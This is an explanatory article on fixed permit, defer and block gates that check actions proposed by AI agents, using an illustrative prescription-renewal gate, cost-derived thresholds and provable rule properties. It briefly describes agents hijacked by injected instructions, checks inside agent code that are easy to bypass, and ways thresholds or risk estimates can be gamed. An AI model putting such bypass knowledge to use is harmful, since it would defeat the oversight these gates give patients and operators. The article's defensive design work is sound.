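# Permit, defer and block gates: fixed threshold rules for AI-assisted decisions

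## What a permit, defer and block gate is

A permit, defer and block gate is a fixed rule applied to an action that an AI system proposes, such as a payment or a prescription renewal, before the action is taken. Separate software compares a few numbers and facts about the proposal with limits that people set in advance, and returns one of three outcomes. *Permit* means the action goes ahead, *defer* means it waits for a person or for more information, and *block* means it does not happen. The person who decides a deferred case is the *reviewer*.

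Much of this is older than today's AI. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), a draft for the body that writes internet standards, borrows a division from network engineering between a decision point, which works out the answer, and an enforcement point, which must consult the decision point before acting. But the gate now controls an AI agent, a program that calls software tools on its own and usually has a language model at its core. The agent also reads emails and documents written by strangers, and some of those contain instructions meant to hijack it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for controls on agents, concludes that nobody should treat the model as a security boundary. Control belongs where a decision becomes an operation on an outside system, because software can inspect the definite form of a tool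 call but not the reasoning behind it.

### From proposal to record

This section uses the example of an AI that renews repeat prescriptions, which is close to a system that already exists. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the company Doctronic to use its AI to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The gate described here is simpler than Doctronic's system and uses illustrative numbers.

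A patient asks for more blood pressure tablets. The AI reviews the patient's history and proposes a renewal, which is only text at this stage. Software then puts the proposal into a fixed format, because a rule can compare fields but cannot reliably interpret prose. Errico's format has six fields: the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identities behind the request, the context of the session so far, and the time. For a renewal, the tool would be the link to the pharmacy, the operation would be "renew", and the parameters would be the drug, dose and number of days.

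The gate uses two scores and a set of facts. The *risk score* estimates how likely or how serious harm from the action is; here it is the probability that the renewal harms the patient. The *uncertainty score* measures how unreliable that estimate is in this case, from 0 to 1. The facts are database entries, such as a known allergy.

The gate evaluates its rule on these inputs, and the enforcement point carries the action out, holds it or refuses it. This doesn't help if the AI can reach the pharmacy another way. *Complete mediation* means that no action can take effect without passing the gate. It depends on how the system's parts are connected, regardless of the rule. In Errico's comparison, a gateway on the network catches every call that uses its protocol but misses a direct connection to a database. A check inside the agent's own code has access to more of the context but is easier to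 bypass. Anthropic documents a check inside the agent for agents that run on its Claude models, in which a function runs before a tool call and can allow, block or alter it. The company's example blocks writes to a type of file where programmers commonly keep passwords.

Last, the software writes a record. The gate is *deterministic* if the same recorded inputs and the same version of the rule always give the same outcome. A language model that scores the same patient twice may return two different scores, so an auditor who wants to replay a decision needs the score that the gate received as well as the patient's file. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, a developer's paper on a model for such decisions, Chandrasekaran (2026) includes the model version, the probabilities, the operating threshold and the final outcome in each record. Errico adds a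 cryptographic signature so that later tampering can be detected.

By this standard, Doctronic's system is only partly a gate. The agreement limits renewals to a closed list of drugs and excludes controlled substances, and a fixed rule can check both conditions. But the company's proposal describes the triggers that send a case to a physician as built into the AI system, and it gives no numbers for the "predetermined safety thresholds" that set them off.

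### The prescription rule and four cases

A *threshold* is the fixed value of a score at which the outcome changes. Let $r$ be the risk score and $u$ the uncertainty score. Let $c$ be "yes" if the patient has a contraindication on the gate's list (a condition that makes the drug unsafe), "no" if the record rules that out, and "unknown" if the record cannot settle it. The rule is:

$$
\text{outcome} = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } c = \text{yes} \\ \text{permit} & \text{if } c = \text{no},\ r \le 0.01,\ u \le 0.2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } c = \text{no},\ r \ge 0.90,\ u \le 0.2 \\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
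$$

The first line is a *hard rule*, a condition that triggers a block regardless of the scores. The *deferral band* is the range of risk scores between 0.01 and 0.90, and its two ends follow from the losses assigned to a harmful renewal, a needless refusal and a review. The limit on $u$ applies to refusals as well as permissions, so a case with a risk score of 0.95 and an uncertainty score of 0.4 goes to the reviewer.

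| Case | Request | Contraindication | Risk score | Uncertainty score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lisinopril, for blood pressure, stable dose | no | 0.004 | 0.08 | permit |
| B | Apixaban, a blood thinner; patient mentions new bruises | no | 0.06 | 0.10 | defer |
| C | Lisinopril; patient is now pregnant | yes | 0.003 | 0.05 | block |
| D | Chlorthalidone, a diuretic; no recent blood test | unknown | 0.006 | 0.12 | defer |

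Case A is the routine request that the arrangement is meant to speed up. In case B, the gate has every input it needs, but the answer is still unclear. Case C has the best scores in the table, but they make no difference because lisinopril can injure a fetus and pregnancy is on the list for that drug. The model may have scored the patient from an old file, but the hard rule applies whatever the reason for the scores.

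Case D is the one that poorly designed software gets wrong. Suppose the list bars chlorthalidone when blood potassium is too low, and nobody has measured this patient's potassium. If the program stores the patient's contraindications as a simple list, that list is empty whether the patient has none or nobody has checked, so $c$ becomes "no" and the gate permits. A separate value for "unknown" prevents this. A gate *fails closed* if it refuses or holds the action when an input is missing or the gate itself is down. Failing closed causes delays. If 1,000 requests arrive evenly over a day and the laboratory feed is down for six hours, a gate that needs the feed for every request holds about 250 of them.

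Doctronic, the real counterpart, routinely works with missing inputs. It checks a pharmacy dispensing record, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such a record may lack, including laboratory values, a recent pregnancy and new diagnoses. The office still advised against requiring access to the full health record. It argued that the list of permitted drugs, 191 of them according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, already leaves out those for which the missing information matters most. Narrowing the range of actions until the gap is harmless is a legitimate alternative to deferring, but it depends on the quality of the list. The same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and requiring a blood panel on file for chlorthalidone. For apixaban, it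 proposes that any sign of bleeding send the request to a physician, with no score involved.

### A fixed rule on uncertain inputs

The rule is deterministic, but the scores it compares usually come from a statistical model, which can fail separately from the rule. If the model had scored case B at 0.006 instead of the correct 0.06, the gate would have followed its rule correctly and permitted the renewal. Proofs about a gate concern only the rule, so they do not guarantee accurate scores. Zagarella makes the same point about security, that anyone who can manipulate the risk signal can manipulate what the gate requires.

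In Chandrasekaran's design, the model outputs probabilities and the thresholds are kept outside it under their own version number, so an operator can make the gate stricter without retraining the model. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which roles to leave with people, concludes that thresholds are configuration that an institution "must own and document". Owning them includes knowing which ones affect the outcome. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) describes a gate that allows automated enforcement only in communities that pass two thresholds, one for how defensible the AI's decisions are and one for how ambiguous the community's rules are. In a test on 109,186 decisions from 270 communities, raising the defensibility threshold from 85 to 90 percent changed nothing, because the ambiguity threshold had already excluded every community that the stricter setting would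 have excluded.

*Calibration*, one of four terms that describe how well scores and thresholds perform together, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in a hundred renewals with a risk score of 0.01 should turn out harmful. Chandrasekaran reports a calibration error of 0.0338, which means that the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy differ by about 3.4 percentage points on average. Another run of the calculation on the same validation data gives 0.0413. An error of this size is respectable for many purposes, but it would be far too large for a permit threshold of 0.01, because an error of three points at the low end of the scale could mean that 4 percent of renewals scored at 0.01 turn out harmful instead of 1 percent.

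*Coverage* is the share of cases that the gate permits without review, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Raising coverage usually raises selective risk too, but a gate that permits nothing saves no work. When Chandrasekaran kept the 90 percent of test cases on which the model was most confident, a score that averages performance over the possible answers rose from 0.825 to 0.863. That 90 percent is coverage in a looser sense, because it also counts confident refusals. At a confidence threshold of 0.85, Chandrasekaran reports an error rate of 4.85 percent, compared with 17.4 percent over the whole test set.

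Those errors concern pairs of sentences, mostly from public collections in which the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, so we can learn very little from them about prescriptions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to set a threshold and the cases it is now applied to. Chandrasekaran advises checking calibration again after any move to a new field.

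### Why three outcomes

A gate with only two outcomes must either permit or block case B. If it permits, about six of every hundred such patients come to harm, and if it blocks, about 94 lose a medicine they could have taken safely. In medicine, refusal is often less cautious than it seems. The Utah office's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication as prescribed.

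Chandrasekaran tried to measure the effect of forcing a model to choose between YES and NO. The model can also answer TBD ("to be determined"), which it learned from labelled examples of insufficient evidence. Without TBD, the averaged score drops from 0.825 to 0.495. Most of that drop is arithmetic, because nearly a third of the test cases are labelled TBD and a model that cannot give that answer must get them all wrong. The count of errors is more informative. Even with TBD available, the model answered YES to 1,729 cases in which the evidence was insufficient, with a mean confidence of 0.74. Adding a confidence threshold of 0.85 would send many of those cases back to review, which is a good argument for using both the threshold and the learned answer.

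Deferral assumes that the reviewer has, or can find, information the gate lacked. Errico warns of reviewers who approve by reflex when requests come too fast, and deferring a decision to such a reviewer only delays its approval.

### Designs with other outcomes

Other designers divide the outcomes differently, and their labels can mislead. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company AI systems, has the outcomes Allow, Deny and Approve, but Approve means that the action is suspended until somebody approves it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), a risk above the maximum leads to escalation or abstention, whereas the prescription gate would refuse. Zagarella objects to the plain choice between permitting and blocking, and proposes levels of assurance that rise with risk. At the lowest level an agent acts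 alone, in between a person confirms its draft, and at the highest it waits for a person's authorization. In *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), which concerns attacks on networked devices, the controller can watch more closely, slow the traffic, block it for a limited time or call an administrator. Graded responses suit network traffic because it can be slowed down. The only obvious equivalent for a prescription is a smaller supply.

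Errico's AARM has five outcomes. ALLOW and DENY correspond to permit and block. MODIFY lets the action proceed with changed parameters. For example, a prescription gate might cut a 90-day renewal to 30 days. The other two outcomes are separate forms of the prescription gate's deferral. STEP_UP pauses the action until a person approves it. DEFER suspends it because the context is insufficient, ambiguous or contradictory. The specification requires DEFER in three situations: a rule refers to a field that is still empty, rules of equal priority conflict, or a confidence score (where the system has one) falls below its threshold.

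Cases B and D show why the split is useful. Case B needs a physician's judgment because no further data will arrive by itself to settle it. Case D needs a blood test, and once the result is in the record, the gate can evaluate the rule again and may permit the renewal without a physician seeing it. Putting both in a single queue wastes the physician's time on requests that only need a lab result.

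If a deferral in AARM times out, the action is denied by default, and a conforming system must not allow it instead. Any action that depends on the result of a deferred one must also wait, and once a set number of actions are deferred at the same time, the system must deny subsequent actions. When several rules apply to one action, AARM uses their priority numbers to decide between them, and defers the action if rules of equal priority conflict. In Claude's hooks, according to the blogger rickhigh, deny overrides defer, defer overrides ask, and ask overrides allow, so a single denial stops the call. AARM is so far a specification, and Errico leaves its speed under load and the fatigue of its human approvers as open problems.

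## How the thresholds are derived from the costs of error

The prescription gate's two risk-score thresholds, 0.01 and 0.90, follow from three costs. Let $p$ be the risk score, read as a probability of harm. Let $H$ be the cost of permitting a harmful act, $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one, and $d$ the cost of a review. Permitting a harmless act and blocking a harmful one cost nothing.

The costs need a common unit, and one physician review is a convenient choice. The prescription gate uses $d = 1$, $H = 100$ and $B = 10$, which means its owners would accept up to 100 reviews to prevent one harmful renewal and up to ten to prevent one needless refusal.

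### Three expected costs

Suppose many cases have the same $p$. If the gate permits them all, a share $p$ turn out harmful, so the average cost is $pH$. If it blocks them all, a share $1-p$ would have been harmless, so the average cost is $(1-p)B$. If it defers them all, the average cost is $d$ when the reviewer is always right, and higher when the reviewer sometimes errs.

The gate should permit when permitting costs no more than a review:

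$$
pH \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{d}{H}
$$

It should block when blocking costs no more than a review:

$$
(1-p)B \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{d}{B}
$$

For any $p$ between the two thresholds, review has the lowest expected cost. With the prescription gate's costs, the permit threshold is 1/100 = 0.01 and the block threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. Case B, the patient on a blood thinner with new bruises, has a risk score of 0.06. Permitting that renewal has an expected cost of 6, blocking it 9.4 and reviewing it 1, so the gate defers. Case A has a risk score of 0.004. Permitting it has an expected cost of 0.4, which is less than the review cost of 1, so the gate permits it.

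Now suppose physicians take several days to answer and patients run out of tablets while they wait. If that raises $d$ to 5, the thresholds become 0.05 and 0.50. Case B still goes to the reviewer, but only just, because permitting costs 6 and deferring costs 5. The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one because a needless refusal costs only 10, so refusing soon becomes better than deferring when each review costs 5.

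If $d$ goes on rising, the two thresholds meet. Setting $d/H$ equal to $1 - d/B$ and solving for $d$ gives

$$
d^{*} = \frac{HB}{H+B} = \frac{100 \times 10}{110} \approx 9.09
$$

and both thresholds then lie at $B/(H+B)$, or about 0.091. At that probability, permitting and blocking each have an expected cost of 9.09. This is the hardest case the gate can meet, so no review is ever worth more than 9.09. If reviews cost more than that, the gate should have two outcomes and a single cut at 0.091.

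| Cost of a review ($d$) | Permit at or below | Block at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 9.09 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

While the band is open, each threshold depends on only one of the two error costs. If a committee decides that a harmful renewal is twice as bad as it had thought, the permit threshold halves to 0.005 and the block threshold stays at 0.90. People can therefore agree on when to permit even if they disagree about how bad a needless refusal is. This is no longer true once the band closes, because the single cut depends on both costs.

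### Earlier versions of the rule

C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject those they could not read clearly. He returned to it in 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) give the two-class version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, where every wrong answer costs 1 and every rejection costs $c$. The best policy is to answer "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above $1-c$, answer "negative" when it is below $c$, and reject in between. This is the gate's rule with $H = B = 1$ and $d = c$. They assume that $c$ is less than 0.5, the value at which the rejection band disappears when both errors cost 1.

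Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability. If $c$ is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. Two classifiers are therefore enough, one trained to tell whether the probability exceeds $c$ and the other whether it exceeds $1-c$. This is useful because probability estimates from flexible models such as neural networks can be unreliable. However, the classifiers are trained for a particular $c$, so a hospital that changes its cost of review has to retrain them. Chandrasekaran's design keeps the thresholds outside the model, which avoids retraining but relies on the model's probability estimates.

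In medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer reached the same structure in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). When a physician suspects a disease, the best choice is to leave the patient untreated if the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", to treat if it is above a "test-treatment threshold", and to order a test if it is in between. Leaving a sick patient untreated corresponds to permitting a harmful act, and treating a healthy one to blocking a harmless act.

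Their formulas also cover tests that make mistakes. In the gate's notation, let $s$ be the share of harmful cases that the test catches and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The two thresholds are then

$$
\frac{d + fB}{sH + fB} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(1-f)B - d}{(1-f)B + (1-s)H}
$$

With a perfect test ($s = 1$, $f = 0$), the thresholds reduce to $d/H$ and $1 - d/B$. Even a fairly good test can change them a lot. One that catches 90 percent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones moves the prescription gate's thresholds from 0.01 and 0.90 to about 0.022 and 0.42. The upper threshold moves most because harmful cases are common at that end, so the test misses more of them, and each miss costs 100.

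Computer scientists call a third version three-way decisions. It comes from rough set theory, a branch of mathematics for describing sets whose members cannot be fully identified from the available information. Yao, in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, describes regions for acceptance, rejection and deferred decision, separated by two thresholds, alpha and beta. The thresholds express how much wrong acceptance and wrong rejection the user will tolerate, and Yao computes them from costs. If the prescription gate measured the probability that a renewal is harmless, rather than the probability that it is harmful, alpha would be 0.99 and beta 0.10.

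The cost of deferral can vary from case to case. Suppose that a physician's time costs 1 and that waiting costs a further 4, but only when the renewal is harmless, since a patient whose tablets would do harm loses nothing by going without them. Deferring a harmless renewal then costs 5 and deferring a harmful one costs 1. Comparing expected costs as before gives thresholds of 0.048 and 0.83. If deferral cost 5 in every case, the thresholds would be 0.05 and 0.50, and the gate would refuse many renewals that it should send to a physician.

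### What an uncertainty threshold adds

The derivation does not use an uncertainty score, but the prescription gate permits only when that score is at most 0.2. If $p$ is a calibrated probability that reflects everything on record, including the uncertainty score, this extra condition only raises the expected cost. Suppose two patients both have $p = 0.005$. For the first, the model assigns nearly all probability to a risk of 0.005. For the second, it assigns a 90 percent probability to a risk of zero and a 10 percent probability to a risk of 0.05, which also averages 0.005. Permitting has an expected cost of 0.5 for each patient. A gate that sends the second patient to a physician incurs a cost of 1 to avoid an expected cost of 0.5.

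Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition because it only requires the average harm rate across all cases with the same score to match that score. Suppose that 1,000 renewals have a risk score of exactly 0.01 and ten of them prove harmful, so the score is calibrated. Suppose also that 800 of these renewals have low uncertainty scores and include two of the harmful ones, while the other 200 have high uncertainty scores and include eight. The harm rate in the uncertain group is 4 percent, four times the permit threshold. Permitting all 1,000 costs 1,000 units. Deferring the uncertain 200 and permitting the rest costs 400 units, with 200 for the reviews and 200 for the two harmful renewals that still get through.

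This also suggests how to choose the limit on uncertainty, which cannot be derived from the three costs alone. A hospital can group its past cases by both scores and set the limit where the observed harm rate among low-risk cases rises above $d/H$. Recomputing $p$ from both scores would be more exact and would leave only one score to compare with the thresholds, but it requires enough past cases at every combination of the two scores, which a hospital may not have.

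The argument for a separate threshold is strongest for cases unlike any the model has seen. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. *Ambiguity rejection* covers cases where the model cannot recover the right answer, either because similar cases turn out differently or because the model has the wrong form for the problem. *Novelty rejection* covers cases too different from the training data, perhaps because of a broken sensor, a changed population or an input designed to mislead the model. Calibration is measured on familiar cases, so there is little evidence that a score of 0.004 is accurate for a very unusual patient. An uncertainty score adds information to the risk score if it detects unfamiliar cases, but not if it only measures how close $p$ is to 0.5, because the thresholds on $p$ already use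 that.

### Uncertainty that a review can and cannot reduce

The derivation assumes that a review settles the question. If a review can't reveal anything more, deferral adds a cost of $d$ and somebody still has to choose between permitting and blocking, so it is always worse than choosing at once. The gate should then use the single threshold of 0.091, even if a review costs only 1. It would permit case B, at 0.06, if a physician could learn nothing from the bruises. Deferring case B is worth its cost because a physician can ask about them.

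Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more information would reduce it and *aleatoric* if it would not. That information can be more facts about the case or more training data. In case D, the patient on a diuretic has no recent blood test. Training the model on another million patients would not reveal this patient's potassium level, but a test costing a few dollars would. A patient with a rare kidney disease may have a complete file, yet the model may still be uncertain because its training data included too few such patients. Further tests would not help the model much, but a specialist might know what to do. Hendrickx and colleagues note that apparent randomness may come from a missing feature, so a case can look aleatoric only because nobody has measured that feature.

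Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, turn the distinction into rules for clinical software. If epistemic uncertainty is above its threshold, the software requests any missing inputs it can identify. If aleatoric uncertainty is above its threshold, the data are complete, and the model's account of which inputs mattered is stable, the software stops suggesting tests and tells the clinician that the uncertainty will remain. Under a third rule, the software multiplies total uncertainty by the severity of the decision and defers to a person if the product is too high. Two more rules cover conflicts with hospital protocols and patients whose measurements do not yet go back far enough to show a trend.

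An invented example illustrates the rules. A 65-year-old with diabetes and kidney disease arrives at hospital mildly confused. The glucose monitor has not sent its data and the blood panel is missing, so the software requests both. The results show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the standard insulin dose now conflicts with the hospital's protocol, so the software proposes a lower dose. The patient's exact response remains unpredictable, but the software recommends no further tests. It leaves the final dose to the clinician because an error could be severe.

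That last deferral fits the cost derivation only if the clinician has something the software lacks, such as a conversation with the patient or the ability to watch for low blood sugar and correct the dose. The rule behind it also differs from a rule on expected cost. It multiplies uncertainty by severity, so a renewal that would almost certainly cause harm could stay below the limit because its uncertainty is low. Outside protocol conflicts, CURE-AI has no equivalent of the gate's block threshold, which refuses an act because harm is likely.

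Zikos and colleagues leave each hospital or unit to set the threshold values and check them against its own patient records. They also suggest that an experienced specialist might work with a wider limit for automatic triage than a junior doctor. The cost derivation supports this if the specialist's time is more expensive, but deferring to a more reliable reviewer is also more valuable, which favours a narrower limit. The framework is conceptual, and Zikos and colleagues have not tested it on patients, records or clinicians.

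### Where published thresholds come from

The derivation also works in reverse. A published permit threshold $t_P$ and block threshold $t_B$ imply the error costs $H = d/t_P$ and $B = d/(1-t_B)$. Readers can quickly check these costs against the designers' stated priorities, but only if the score is a probability, which it often isn't.

Cohen, Nissanholtz-Gannot and Adler (2026), in *The AI inversion model*, propose an ethics check for medical recommendations that approves those scoring below 0.45 and rejects those scoring above 0.55. They call both values "heuristic placeholders" for a theoretical demonstration and say that ethics committees would have to set real ones. Neither threshold covers scores from 0.45 to 0.55. A rejection halts the process for human oversight, so it is closer to the gate's deferral than to its block.

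To compute the score, software converts the recommendation into a list of numbers and measures how closely it resembles each of two reference points, one for extreme indifference to the patient and one for justified care. The score is the first similarity divided by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.55 does not measure how often such recommendations do harm. The design also updates the reference points every 24 hours, so the same recommendation could fall on different sides of a fixed threshold on different days. Even if the score were a probability of harm, these thresholds would imply that a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad and that a review is nearly half as bad as either, which few hospitals would accept.

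*When Not to Automate* gives more reasons for its numbers. It scores each job on four risks, such as the loss of unwritten expertise, and advises against full automation if any score reaches 0.70. The first reason for this threshold is that regulators already require human oversight for jobs that score above it on regulatory exposure. The second is that lost expertise and trust are hard to recover, whereas an organization that keeps people doing a job can still automate it later. The third is that in four example jobs, the threshold could rise by at least 14 percent without changing the outcome.

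The robustness check is weak evidence. The four jobs are stylised profiles, and the three that fail score 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83, well above the 0.70 threshold. A very small shift would change the outcome for a job at 0.71. The argument from irreversibility is better. Its premise is, in effect, that wrongly automating is worse than wrongly refraining, which supports a cautious threshold but doesn't show that 0.70 is cautious. The score is a weighted sum of questionnaire answers, so only a record of outcomes could show whether 0.70 is strict or lax. If the score were a probability and the threshold a single cut, 0.70 would imply that wrongly refraining is more than twice as bad as wrongly automating, the opposite of the paper's premise. The paper acknowledges that staff at Santander AI Lab agreed on the values among themselves and that a comparison with past automation decisions has produced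 no results yet.

Older safety regulation has the advantage that its limits usually refer to real frequencies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed limits in several industries and found that many industries use two. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable. If the risk is between the two, the operator must reduce it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In the British nuclear industry, for example, the risk of death to a member of the public, per year of a plant's operation, is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The middle band resembles the gate's deferral band, except that it requires extra safety measures instead of a reviewer.

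Even these limits seldom come from a calculation of costs. Most regulators seem to have copied them from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but they differ widely on accidents that kill many people. For 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues name shipping as a notable exception, because its regulators worked out how much benefit to society would justify the risk of one death. The regulators took that ratio from aviation and estimated the benefits from company revenues. An explicit calculation can still rest on a crude estimate, but other people can see the estimate and challenge it.

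A threshold also depends on how many kinds of harm the score covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. Similarly, if a prescription gate had separate scores for bleeding, kidney damage and drug interactions, each with a permit threshold of 0.01, it could permit a renewal with a total risk of nearly 0.03.

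### Whether a threshold should decide or only inform

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose systems. In their review, Koessler and colleagues ask whether a limit on estimated risk should determine whether a company trains or releases such a system, or be one consideration among several.

A company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. If it commits to a fixed limit before anyone estimates the risk, it cannot adjust the limit to suit the estimate. The commitment also links the estimate to an action, which makes a risk assessment harder to ignore. If the company measures different dangers in the same unit, it can apply the same standard to a cyberattack as to a biological weapon.

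The risks are hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that can't change a fixed limit may also be tempted to adjust the estimate instead. Estimating these risks involves so much judgment that the company can steer the result below the limit and present it as a measurement. Koessler and colleagues suggest several defences, such as outside assessors, checks by the regulator, and a separate assessor for each step of a possible attack.

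They conclude that risk thresholds should inform these decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. A company that crossed one might have to tell its board or its regulator, who could then have the power to stop the project. For the decision itself, they prefer capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do in tests, because tests are more reliable than risk estimates. This is reasonable, but it loses part of the benefit of commitment. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if it considered the benefits large or the estimates unreliable. A company with a model to sell is likely to get those judgments wrong in its own favour.

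The case for committing to a threshold in advance applies almost unchanged to single decisions. A clinic with a long queue has a reason to treat a borderline renewal as acceptable, and a fixed threshold removes that choice. There is still a temptation to lower the estimates, but it affects the design of the gate instead of the individual case. A vendor that wants more automatic renewals could train a model whose scores run low, or argue for a low value of $H$. A hospital can guard against this by choosing the costs itself and checking the scores against outcomes that the vendor did not supply.

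The objection about poor estimates is weaker for decisions that recur often. A company releases a frontier model a few times a year, under different conditions each time, but a busy prescription service can follow up thousands of similar renewals. If 300 comparable renewals pass without harm, the service can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate is no more than about 1 percent. It has to trace the patients, and new patients may differ from earlier ones, but it can at least find out if its scores are wrong.

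Using the score to "inform but not determine" decisions would also require a lot of human work here, because a person would have to look at every renewal and the gate would permit nothing by itself. With three outcomes, the score doesn't have to play the same role in every case. It determines the outcome outside the deferral band and only informs the reviewer's decision within it. Where the estimates are poor, it makes sense to widen the band until the only cases outside it are those for which the scores have proved reliable.

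The objection still fully applies to rare and very severe harms. If an error is a million times as bad as a review, the permit threshold is one in a million, and a service would need about three million harmless cases to confirm that it was meeting the threshold, which is more than any realistic trial would provide. The indirect approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend for capability thresholds is better. People use rough risk estimates beforehand to choose facts that are easier to check, and the gate then acts on those facts. The Utah office's proposed bleeding rule for apixaban works this way.

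## What can be proved about the rule itself

Once an institution has set its thresholds, the rule is a very short program, so people can prove properties of it that they cannot prove of the statistical model that produces the scores. Most of these proofs are easy, but their assumptions are harder to check. If an assumption fails, a gate with every property described here can still permit something harmful.

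### Checking every combination of inputs

The prescription rule uses three inputs. The contraindication field $c$ has three values, and the rule otherwise depends only on which of three ranges the risk score $r$ falls into and whether the uncertainty score $u$ is above its limit. That makes 18 combinations, few enough to check by hand.

| Contraindication and uncertainty | $r \le 0.01$ | $0.01 < r < 0.90$ | $r \ge 0.90$ |
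|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ = no, $u \le 0.2$ | permit | defer | block |
| $c$ = no, $u > 0.2$ | defer | defer | defer |
| $c$ = unknown, any $u$ | defer | defer | defer |
| $c$ = yes, any $u$ | block | block | block |

A rule is *total* if every input has an outcome. The prescription rule is total because its last line, "otherwise defer", covers every input the other lines don't. In the medical ethics check proposed by Cohen and colleagues, inputs that fall in the gap between the two thresholds have no outcome, so the check is not total.

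Totality should also cover inputs that should not occur, such as a missing risk score. A program often receives a missing score as a special "not a number" value, and any test of whether that value is above or below a threshold returns "false". In the prescription rule, such a score fails every test, so the case goes to the reviewer. If a programmer reordered the score tests to block at 0.90 or more, defer above 0.01 and otherwise permit, the rule would give the same result for every valid score but would permit a renewal that has no score.

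The rule is *monotonic* in the risk score, meaning that a higher score never leads to a more lenient outcome. Reading each row of the table from left to right proves this. The rule is not monotonic in the uncertainty score, because at a risk of 0.90 or more, raising $u$ above 0.2 turns a block into a deferral. This is deliberate, since a person should review a refusal that rests on an unreliable score. Still, raising the risk or uncertainty score, or changing $c$ to "unknown", never turns a block or deferral into a permit. A patient who makes a file look strange can therefore get a human review instead of a refusal, but not an automatic renewal.

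When a rule has more inputs, software has to check it. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) describe a tool that rates how exposed an AI project is to known kinds of attack. Assessors score each security control from 0 to 3, and compiled rules turn those scores into a rating for each attack. They formally verified that every possible combination of scores gets a rating within the allowed range, and that strengthening a control never causes an attack to be rated as easier. The tool assesses projects and doesn't stop actions, but the same method would work for any gate whose inputs have a limited range.

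### Replaying a decision

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) states as a proposition that its gate for company agents is deterministic. The gate can allow an action, send it to review or deny it. If the request, the policy version, the way evidence is processed, the threshold for accepting evidence and the time of evaluation are the same, the decision and its reasons are also the same. The proof is that the program computes the decision from these inputs alone, with no random step.

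The time of evaluation is easy to forget. If the prescription rule required a blood test from the last 90 days, an auditor who replayed an old decision next year would have to use the original date, or every test would be out of date.

Replay also requires an unaltered record. In VeriWeave, each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. As Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who controls the whole store can recompute the chain. The operator therefore has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else, or sign it.

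### Which rule wins

VeriWeave denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it sends the action to review if a matching rule requires it, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions. Adding an allow rule therefore cannot reverse a denial, because the deny rule still matches. The order in which the program reads the rules does not affect the decision.

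A system that ranks rules by priority number, as Errico's AARM does, lacks this guarantee, since a permissive rule with a higher priority can override an existing block. But the guarantee also means that nobody can add an exception as a separate rule. To exempt some patients from a block, somebody must edit the block itself, with as much care as went into the original.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also prove *evidence monotonicity*. When no deny rule matches, removing required evidence can turn an allow into a review, but never a review into an allow. Each requirement names a type of document, so ten weak documents cannot replace one approved change record. This protects against missing evidence that supports an action, but not against missing evidence that opposes it. If a pregnancy record triggers the block on lisinopril, deleting the record removes the trigger, and the outcome then depends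 on whether $c$ becomes "unknown" or "no".

### Required conditions and weighted sums

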